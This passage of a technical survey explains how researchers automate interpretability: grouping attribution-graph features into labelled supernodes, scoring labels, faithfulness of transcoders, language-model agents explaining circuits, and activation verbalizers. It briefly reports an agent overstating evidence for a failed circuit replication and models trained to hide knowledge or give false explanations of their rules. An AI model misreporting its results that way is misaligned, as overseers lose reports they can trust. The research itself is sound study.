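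Researchers then combine features that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode with a single label. One feature in the "Texas" supernode responds to law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning is irrelevant to the Dallas prompt but might matter on another, so a supernode's label describes its role on one prompt and may not fit others.

Grouping also compensates for features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that each "say during" feature was active on only some of them.

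In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" supernode activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". This matches the description "it recalls the state, then the state's capital". But the graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut.

The labels were tested by suppressing one supernode at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

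Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels before they saw these results, which makes the agreement more convincing. However, some of the agreement is automatic, because their method holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, which forces direct effects before that layer to match the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph in broad terms, and longer to validate that understanding. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping with several clustering methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

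### Scoring a label with a second model

Automation requires a way to judge labels without a person. Steven Bills and others at OpenAI introduced the usual method in 2023 for labelling single neurons. One language model, the explainer, sees texts in which the neuron's activity is marked and writes a label. Another, the simulator, sees only the label and the unmarked texts, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The label's score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $p_i$ and the true values $v_i$:

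$$r = \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true values, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Here is an invented example with two candidate labels for the same neuron:

| Token | True value | Predicted from "cities in Texas" | Predicted from "words about places" |
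|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| state | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| containing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dallas | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Score | | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The more specific label scores higher. But "Dallas" would lead to the same predictions as "cities in Texas" and get the same score, because no other Texan city appears in the text. A high score therefore shows only that a label fits the examples used for scoring.

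### ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole process, from tracing a circuit to labelling it. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and a set of questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Instead of training a transcoder, they traced the model's own MLP neurons. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Trace the circuit. Starting from the five highest logits, compute activation times gradient for every neuron and keep those that contribute at least 0.5% of the total.
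2. Build an attribution profile for each neuron. The profile consists of two lists. The input attribution shows how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt, and the output contribution shows how much the neuron adds to each of the top logits.
3. Measure how similar each pair of neurons is, using both lists.
4. Group the neurons by spectral clustering. This method treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network, and divides the network into a chosen number of groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. For the capitals questions, the number was 64.
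5. Label the groups. An explainer writes several candidate labels for the inputs and several for the outputs, and a simulator scores them. Another model condenses the best label of each kind into a short name.

In the third step, the pipeline computes one cosine similarity between the two neurons' input lists and another between their output lists, and sets any negative value to zero. It combines the two similarities with the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, and averages the result over the prompts on which both neurons appear. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with an input similarity of 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Their output similarity is negative, so it is set to 0. An ordinary mean would give 0.45, but the harmonic mean gives 0, so the neurons are unlikely to end up in the same group.

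When Arora and colleagues applied standard clustering methods to the same data, 10% to 23% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output. With the harmonic mean, the figure was 0.1% or less.

To test the labelling step separately, they took eight supernodes that people had already put together for the Dallas question. A human expert and the explainer models saw the same examples and wrote labels, and simulators scored both sets:

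| Supernode | Input label, model | Input label, human | Output label, model | Output label, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The models did about as well as the expert on inputs and better on outputs, but the comparison favours the models. Each model score is the best of 20 attempts, and Arora and colleagues found that going from 5 attempts to 20 substantially improved the input scores. A language model also did the scoring, and labels written by a language model may be easier for it to use.

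They then ran the full pipeline and silenced one cluster at a time. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a cluster labelled "capital city first token", it answered "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4%. Without one labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. These results fit the labels well. However, in the published results for this prompt, silencing any other cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" by no more than ten percentage points, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the other labels are right.

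The short names are also not very stable. The same cluster seems to appear as "western state capitals" in one of the paper's tables and as "Montana capitals" in another.

Arora and colleagues contrast their pipeline with verbalizers, which are models trained to turn activations directly into text.

### Asking a model to sort the descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler method. They described each feature in words and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, sort the descriptions into groups. Their graphs came from Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, and used a separate transcoder for each layer.

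GPT-5 mini first writes a short description of every feature, using five texts that activate it and the tokens that it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the features in three phases. First, it proposes and names groups for the 50 most influential features. Next, it goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to a group or leaves it out. Finally, it merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features. The instructions require it to keep features for a concept separate from features that promote saying it, so it can't merge "Texas" with "say Texas". The process costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585.

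Patel and colleagues tested the pipeline on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. It produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country on 97 of them. On two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but the pipeline did not group them, and on the last there were no such features.

GPT-5 mini could have predicted the right answer from the prompt alone, since its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Its instructions also favour keeping groups that represent intermediate steps, but they require it to take group names from the feature descriptions. An intervention also supports the result. Suppressing the intermediate supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely.

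They also compared their groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a model had to pick out which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a supernode. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automated groups of similar size. The automated groups did better partly because the pipeline had used the same descriptions to form them, whereas people can also consider how features are connected. When the model had to match supernodes to raw text instead, it scored about 82% for both kinds of group.

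The method did much worse on arithmetic. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernode names described any part of a mechanism for adding. About 65% referred to tokens in the problem, such as "plus sign", and 29% to saying a number. None of the example graphs showed the size path or the last-digit path. Yet these groups scored 87% on the matching test, where guessing would give 10%. Patel and colleagues concluded that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it explains anything.

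The labelling model, GPT-5 mini, also had less information about each feature than the people who found the two paths. Ameisen and colleagues had plotted how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, while GPT-5 mini had five snippets of ordinary text per feature.

Annotating graphs takes few enough resources that researchers can search for interesting ones instead of choosing prompts by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and had another model pick the ten most promising for human review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features may therefore reflect planning ahead, but the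 researchers did not test this with an intervention.

### Probe prompting

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they respond to four or five specially written prompts, called probes. A language model extracts the main concepts from the original prompt and writes probes with a similar structure, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The pipeline runs the probes and records the token on which each feature is most active.

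The pipeline labelled one feature in the Dallas graph "Say (capital)" because, across the probes, it was most active on "is", "the" and "as", and the word "capital" came soon after each of them. In the Dallas prompt alone, the feature was most active on "is", so it might have seemed to detect that word.

Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles:

- A dictionary feature always peaks on the same content word, such as "Texas".
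- A concept feature peaks on several related content words.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the text, without a clear peak.
- A "say X" feature peaks on function words, such as "is" or "the", and appears in layer 7 or later. Its name comes from the nearest content word that it seems to promote.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can check why a feature ended up in a particular supernode. However, Birardi and Paulo chose the thresholds by trial and error on a few circuits and did not measure how much the results depend on them. They suggest that an agent could eventually choose each probe based on the results of the previous one.

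The Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B had 1,182 features, and the pipeline grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes. About 53% of the influence from input to output passed through these supernodes, compared with 30% for a human-labelled version of the graph. This gain is modest, given that the human version used only 21 features.

In the main test, the researchers swap features between graphs. For example, to turn an answer about California into one about Texas, they suppress the California graph's features labelled with the city, state and capital, and amplify the corresponding features from the Texas graph. The swap succeeds if the model's continuation includes the first piece of the new capital's name.

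| Features used in the swap | Success over 2,450 pairs of states |
|---|---|
| Labelled by the pipeline | 72.8% |
| Random, with the same number in each layer | 0.7% |
| Most influential in the graph, regardless of label | 4.2% |

These figures count a pair as a success if it works at any of several strengths or, for the labelled features, with any combination of the three groups. The two controls were also searched over strengths, so searching over strengths alone can't explain the difference. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the pipeline's labels succeeded 40 times and the human labels 38 times, effectively a tie.

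The test checks the labels better as a set than individually, because one of the three groups contains features for the answer itself. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" may well make the model say "Austin" whether or not the "Texas" label is correct. Birardi and Paulo found that the best combinations usually involved the intermediate and answer groups, and that using all three was often worse.

In other domains, swaps worked on 78% of pairs for naming a book's author from one of its characters, 42% for naming the founder of the company behind a product, and 19% for giving a painter's first name. Without human labels for comparison, it's hard to know whether the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder caused the low figures.

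### Why plausible labels can be wrong

Top examples show the text around the point where a feature is active, but the text that activated it may be much earlier, and its effect may come much later. Arora and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the preceding eight tokens accounted for most of what activated a neuron only in the first three layers. They also found that the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half of the time, so looking at the next token after the neuron fired would not show this effect.

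Two features can also have nearly identical top examples but different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features that were active on "What is the color of grass?" and seemed to represent green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature connected mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

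They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature in each group affected the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A rank of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
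| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The model did little better than chance when given only top examples. Information about downstream features helped more than promoted tokens did, but the task remained difficult. The study is small and is presented as preliminary.

A feature that is active just before a word may make the model less likely to produce that word. Lindsey and colleagues found one in the Dallas graph that activates when "Austin" is the likely next word but lowers the logit for "Austin". They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate the feature most strongly would probably label it "say Austin", the opposite of its direct effect.

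Labels can also be wrong when the effect is in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled the 6 + 9 feature in the addition circuit as detecting sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 often followed it in the top examples. They corrected the label only because they could check every two-digit sum. No such complete check exists for other features, such as those related to refusing a request.

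ADAG's profiles include effects on the output, but its labels can still fail to predict what an intervention does. Arora and colleagues applied the pipeline to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking several leftover pills at once. Without intervention, 28% of responses were harmful. Silencing a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. But silencing "medication safety deflection" reduced it to 0%, and silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what the labels would suggest. One possible reason is that the pipeline traced only the first token of the reply, whereas the experiment judged whole replies.

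### When the replacement model takes a different route

A label can describe a transcoder feature perfectly and still be wrong about the original model, if the two compute the answer in different ways. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example small enough to inspect. The original network takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It handles each number separately, with one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones:

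$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned the same solution as the original network. He then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected $p$ and output the whole answer at once, although the original network treats $p$ like any other input.

Training favours memorising $p$ because it penalises active features. Handling $p$ in the original way needs three active features, one for each 1 in $p$, while a memorised answer needs only one feature. Olah found that this kind of memorisation depended on how often $p$ was repeated, multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

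The difference becomes visible when the input changes slightly. Suppose the special feature has the activation $\text{ReLU}(2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - 5)$ and writes this value to each of the first three outputs. On $p$, the activation is 1 and the outputs are correct. If $x_2$ falls to 0.9, the original network outputs 1, 0.9 and 1, but the special feature's activation falls to 0.8, so the transcoder outputs 0.8 three times. A graph built from this transcoder would show each output depending on all three inputs, although each output of the original network depends on only one.

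Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, uses this difference. During training, it penalises the transcoder if its outputs respond to small changes in the input differently from the original network's. This removed the memorising feature in the toy model, though some other features were still slightly off. He doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, because superposition also affects how outputs respond to small changes.

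Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the original model takes. The sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, so writing to an extra layer can add less to the penalty than activating another feature. An early "Dallas" feature could end up writing the information needed for "Austin" directly into later layers, even if the original model goes through "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not. The direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the Claude graph could be a real shortcut or partly a result of the transcoder skipping steps. The successful swap of Texas for California supports the two-step path but doesn't show whether the model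 also has the shortcut.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the local replacement model matches the original by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph predicted fairly well what happened in the original model when they removed the first feature, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing experiments, but less reliable as descriptions of long chains of steps.

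Tracing the model's own neurons, as ADAG does, avoids the risk that a transcoder has learned a different computation from the model's. The graph is still an approximation, because ADAG holds attention weights fixed when computing gradients. Neurons are also harder to label. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, it placed only 22% of them in supernodes, compared with 60% of transcoder features. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" supernode but the neuron graph did not.

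## Using language-model agents to explain circuit components

In the labelling methods described so far, a researcher decides beforehand what data a language model will see. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It can write code, run it on the network under study, read the result and choose its next experiment.

The agents described here start from a circuit that someone has already located. They must explain in words what each attention head and MLP layer does and what the whole circuit computes. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that people still do most of this explaining, although software can now do much of the work of locating circuits.

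### How HYVE analyses a component

Khan and colleagues built a system called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which works through a circuit one component at a time. Their running example is the task that illustrated Tracr earlier: at each position, output the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The circuit consists of an MLP layer in the first layer and an attention head in the second. HYVE sees a few inputs with their outputs but no description of the task. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it analysed the MLP layer as follows:

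1. Observation: It compared the MLP layer's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, while the outputs for "a", "b" and "c" were within about 0.07 of each other.
2. Hypothesis: It proposed that the MLP layer detects whether the current token is "x" and writes the answer to the residual stream in the same way at every position.
3. Intervention: It replaced the MLP layer's output for "x" with its output for another token, then did the reverse. The normalized effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, close to a complete switch.
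4. Classification: It gave the MLP layer the tag "indicator", which was correct, and wrote a one-sentence description.

If the intervention contradicts the hypothesis, HYVE returns to the second step with the rejected hypothesis added to its prompt. It can try up to three hypotheses per component, and its instructions favour rejection when a result is ambiguous. If all three fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. HYVE receives the list of possible tags only after it has analysed every component, so the list can't influence its hypotheses.

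HYVE also described the head in the second layer as computing the running fraction, but added that it attends more to positions with an "x". According to the reference description, it attends evenly. For the input "x a c x", the MLP layer supplies the values 1, 0, 0 and 1. Attending evenly gives their average, ½, which is the correct fraction. If each "x" had twice the weight of the other tokens, the head would output (2 + 2)/6, or ⅔.

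One proposed test of this head replaced its output with an average and measured the change in the model's answers. That can show the head is needed, but not how it divides its attention. Khan and colleagues gave the description partial credit.

### A benchmark with known roles

Scoring such explanations requires circuits whose components have known roles, so Khan and colleagues built their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, on *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 small transformers. All but two of these start as a RASP program that Tracr compiles into weights. A second transformer is then trained to match the compiled one under interchange interventions, with a penalty if components outside the intended circuit affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained model, but researchers still know which component corresponds to which variable in the program.

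Khan and colleagues used these 84 models, with 163 components in total, and wrote a description of each component based on the program. They left out the other two, which perform indirect object identification, because an agent might remember the published circuit. They also gave each component one of five tags:

| Tag | Type | Role | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
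| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a property of the current token | 15 |
| Aggregator | Head | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Router | Head | Moves content from one position to another | 11 |

The reference descriptions come from the program, and the mapping links the program's variables to the components' outputs. The mapping alone doesn't guarantee that a trained head has the attention pattern the program suggests, so it would be worth checking details like even attention in the trained head too.

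Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the written answers. They scored each component description as wrong (0), partly right (½) or right (1), and each description of the whole task as wrong or right. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two models' scores. These scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample of ten tasks.

| Model | Role tags | Component descriptions | Overall task | Code runs without errors |
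|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The Qwen model dates from 2025 and the other three from the first half of 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because HYVE has access to each component's type (head or MLP layer) and each tag applies to only one type. Without running any experiments, it could tag 104 of the 163 components (64%) correctly by calling every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator. Qwen's 0.67 is barely above that. Describing the components is a harder test, and the best average score on it was 0.59.

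### Why the task is easier to name than the mechanism

HYVE can often work out the task from the input-output examples alone. For example, if the input "c x a" gives 0, ½ and ⅓, it can guess the rule without looking inside the model. HYVE's final prompt also includes an instruction to trust the examples over the mechanisms when the two conflict. It can therefore name the task correctly even if it has misunderstood the components.

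Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks, with the same language model and information as HYVE but without its fixed steps. Claude Code named the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HYVE did, but carried out a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the model it was meant to explain.

HYVE's experiments still helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 without the observation stage and to 0.65 without the interventions. Removing either stage also lowered the other three models' scores, though sometimes by only 0.01 or 0.02.

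Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call the general problem the elicitation confounder: if questioning a model is enough to predict its behaviour, a correct prediction doesn't show that looking inside helped. They also derive a limit on how much an internal tool can add. Let $D$ be a record of the model's past answers, $V$ its own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new input $X$. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

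$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much information the tool's output adds about the answer, beyond what the record, the explanation and the new input already provide. If it adds none, the tool can't improve accuracy. If it adds 0.005 nats, a standard unit of information, accuracy can rise by at most five percentage points.

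They then trained 720 small models to follow hidden decision rules. Some models explained their rules truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one. An agent saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict further answers. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, but circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

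*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested three families of tools that read activations and found that none helped agents predict a model's behaviour better than they could from a transcript alone. But in *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues had agents answer plain-language questions by following the connections in an attribution graph. On three tasks, including drawing out knowledge that a model had been trained to hide, the agents matched or outperformed methods that did not use the graph.

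### Where the loop fails

To find out where HYVE goes wrong, Khan and colleagues rated its intermediate steps on 17 components. The three proprietary models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, averaging 1.94 out of 2. Qwen averaged 1.41 because it often added details its observations did not support.

The experiments were weaker. GPT-5.4 designed the best ones, averaging 1.71 out of 2, ahead of Gemini (1.41), Claude (1.24) and Qwen (0.71). But the two human raters agreed only modestly on these scores, so small differences between models mean little.

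In a spam-detection task, HYVE found high activations in a few neurons of an MLP layer. It generated the hypothesis that the layer collected information from earlier tokens, which an MLP layer can't do without attention. The proposed test was to disable one of the neurons and check whether performance fell. A fall would have shown that the neuron mattered, but not that the layer collected information from earlier tokens.

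Only about half of GPT-5.4's code ran, so many of its well-designed tests produced no evidence. The models often gave arrays the wrong shape, misused the supplied functions, or miscounted positions because of the special token at the start of the text. Claude wrote the most reliable code and left the fewest components without a supported hypothesis. Better tools might fix many of the coding errors, but they wouldn't fix experiments that test the wrong claim.

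Newer agents also do better at finding patterns than at establishing causes. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents, including Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find a feature for a given concept among 131,072 candidates. On choosing a feature that responds selectively to the concept, the best agent scored 92.91, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. On steering, which measures how much amplifying the feature brings the concept into the model's output, the best agent scored 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the expert features. The agents designed useful comparisons but often misread the results.

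### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark models are tiny, and each has only one algorithmic circuit, so Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using prompts of the form "A+B+C=". *All for One* (2025) had already found that the model does the meaningful computation late and at the last token, after a few middle layers bring in information from the other tokens.

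Khan and colleagues picked ten components and worked out their roles with interventions on 99 prompts that the model answers correctly. One head carries A to the last token and another carries B. Three heads can carry C, and two of them are backups. (L15H3 means head 3 in layer 15.)

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| L15H31 | 98% |
| L15H3 | 75% |
| L15H3 and L15H31 | 41% |
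| L15H3, L15H31 and L16H1 | 12% |

HYVE first proposed that L16H1 was a main carrier of C, but switching the head off had no effect on accuracy. It then proposed that L16H1 was a backup and switched off all three heads together. Accuracy dropped much further, which supported the second explanation.

Four of the other components were included because they are misleading. If you multiply their outputs by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens, the correct answer often ranks high. But removing any one of them barely changes the model's accuracy.

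Three people rated the explanations:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best component descriptions on the benchmark of tiny models but the worst on the larger model, mainly because it often treated signals such as the logit lens as proof of a causal role. The larger-model test covered only ten components, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 is too small to support a firm ranking. Gemini's drop still suggests that benchmark scores on tiny models may not predict performance on a larger one.

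### Testing agents on published circuits

Researchers can also evaluate an agent by checking whether it reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. Tal Haklay and colleagues tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and gave it six published circuits. Two perform indirect object identification. The other four predict years later than a given year, complete acronyms, recall the colours of objects, and track which object is in which box.

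The agent could inspect attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations, using the supplied prompts or its own. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same language model a fixed set of results to interpret in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper.

Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations, but the agent did about as well as the single pass. This seems to conflict with HYVE's results, where removing a stage lowered the task scores. The results may differ because the published circuits are easier to guess or remember, which would leave less for experiments to add.

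The comparison also gives no credit for good intermediate research. When the agent studied one of the Name Mover Heads, it tried prompts about companies and reported that the head did not respond to them as it did to people, a test the single pass couldn't have run. However, the agent concluded that the head carries structural information instead of the identity of a name, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence that its OV circuit copies names.

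### Memory, guesswork and doubtful labels

Haklay and colleagues found three reasons to distrust an agent's agreement with published work, the first of which is memorisation. Claude Opus 4.1, like GPT-5, could describe the name-identification circuit from memory, including many of the exact layer and head numbers. But during the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task. Most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and some were wrong, so memorisation would be easy to miss.

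To see how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with a randomly shuffled version:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy changed little until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, then fell substantially, so memory can't explain all of the accuracy. The stability at lower values is harder to interpret. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the correct name, $\alpha = 0.6$ leaves 0.32 there and moves 0.48 to a random token. If that token changes from prompt to prompt, one could still identify the correct name by comparing prompts, without remembering anything.

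Memorisation may also lead an agent to overstate its results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to replicate the name-identification circuit. The agent reported that the evidence strongly supported its conclusion, although its circuit had retained −4.2% of the original performance. A second agent caught the contradiction when it checked the code and results.

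An agent can also guess a circuit's published explanation without having read it. Claude said that it did not recognise the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but it proposed a plausible algorithm from one example. The algorithm was to link each object to its box, store the links, identify the box in question, and retrieve its object, which broadly matched the published account. Guessing is also easier because the judge chooses from only two to seven possible descriptions for each circuit. In the circuit that predicts years, one description covers all the MLP layers and the other covers all the heads, so the type of component is enough to choose between them.

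Finally, the published labels may be wrong. One head in the name-identification circuit of Pythia-160M, a small open model, was labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 examples of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label might still be reasonable for the original task, which used a narrower range of text. But the agent also found no consistent previous-token pattern, and the evaluation would count its disagreement with the label as an error.

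The circuit for tracking boxes has a similar problem. It includes 40 heads labelled "value fetchers", which are said to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Across 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the correct object 90% of the time and another only 2% of the time. Applying the logit lens to a third head's output showed that it favoured an incorrect object from the prompt in 66% of cases.

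### Swapping heads that share a label

To avoid relying on published answers, Haklay and colleagues proposed a test based on functional interchangeability. If two heads do the same job, the model should behave almost the same after they exchange weights. For every pair of heads, the researchers swapped the QK circuits, then separately swapped the OV circuits, and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities:

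$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the swap leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. The researchers then calculated a silhouette score for each grouping of heads. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

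$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The average over all heads measures the quality of the grouping:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
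| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored above random ones on every circuit, which suggests that the test detects something real. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones. The exception was the name circuit in Pythia-160M, where score and agreement were almost unrelated.

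The test covers only attention heads, and it scores how an agent groups them but not how it labels the groups. An agent that grouped the heads correctly but exchanged the labels "Name Mover" and "Induction" would get the same score. Redundant heads are also hard to test. Two of the heads in the Llama addition circuit can each be removed without affecting accuracy, so swapping their weights might also change very little even if they do different things.

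The test also does not solve the problem of memorisation. On the name circuit in GPT-2 small, an agent that had memorised the published groups could score 0.21 by reciting them, without running any experiments.

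## Translating activations into prose with trained models

A verbalizer is a model trained to turn an activation vector directly into text, without the experiments an agent has to run before it can explain a component. It can write a whole paragraph about the vector instead of a short label for one feature. The paragraph is hard to check because nobody has a list of what an activation vector contains.

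### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one model to describe an activation in words. To check the description, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the words alone.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, uses three copies of the same language model. The target model stays fixed and supplies activations from one layer, often about two thirds of the way through. The verbalizer receives one of these vectors in place of a token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads the paragraphs and outputs a vector. Training has two stages:

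1. Warm start: Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point. It writes down what a language model would probably be tracking at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. Reinforcement learning: The verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Updates to the verbalizer make descriptions with small errors more likely, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote after the first stage.

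Both models work to reduce the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the vector that the reconstructor builds from the description. To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

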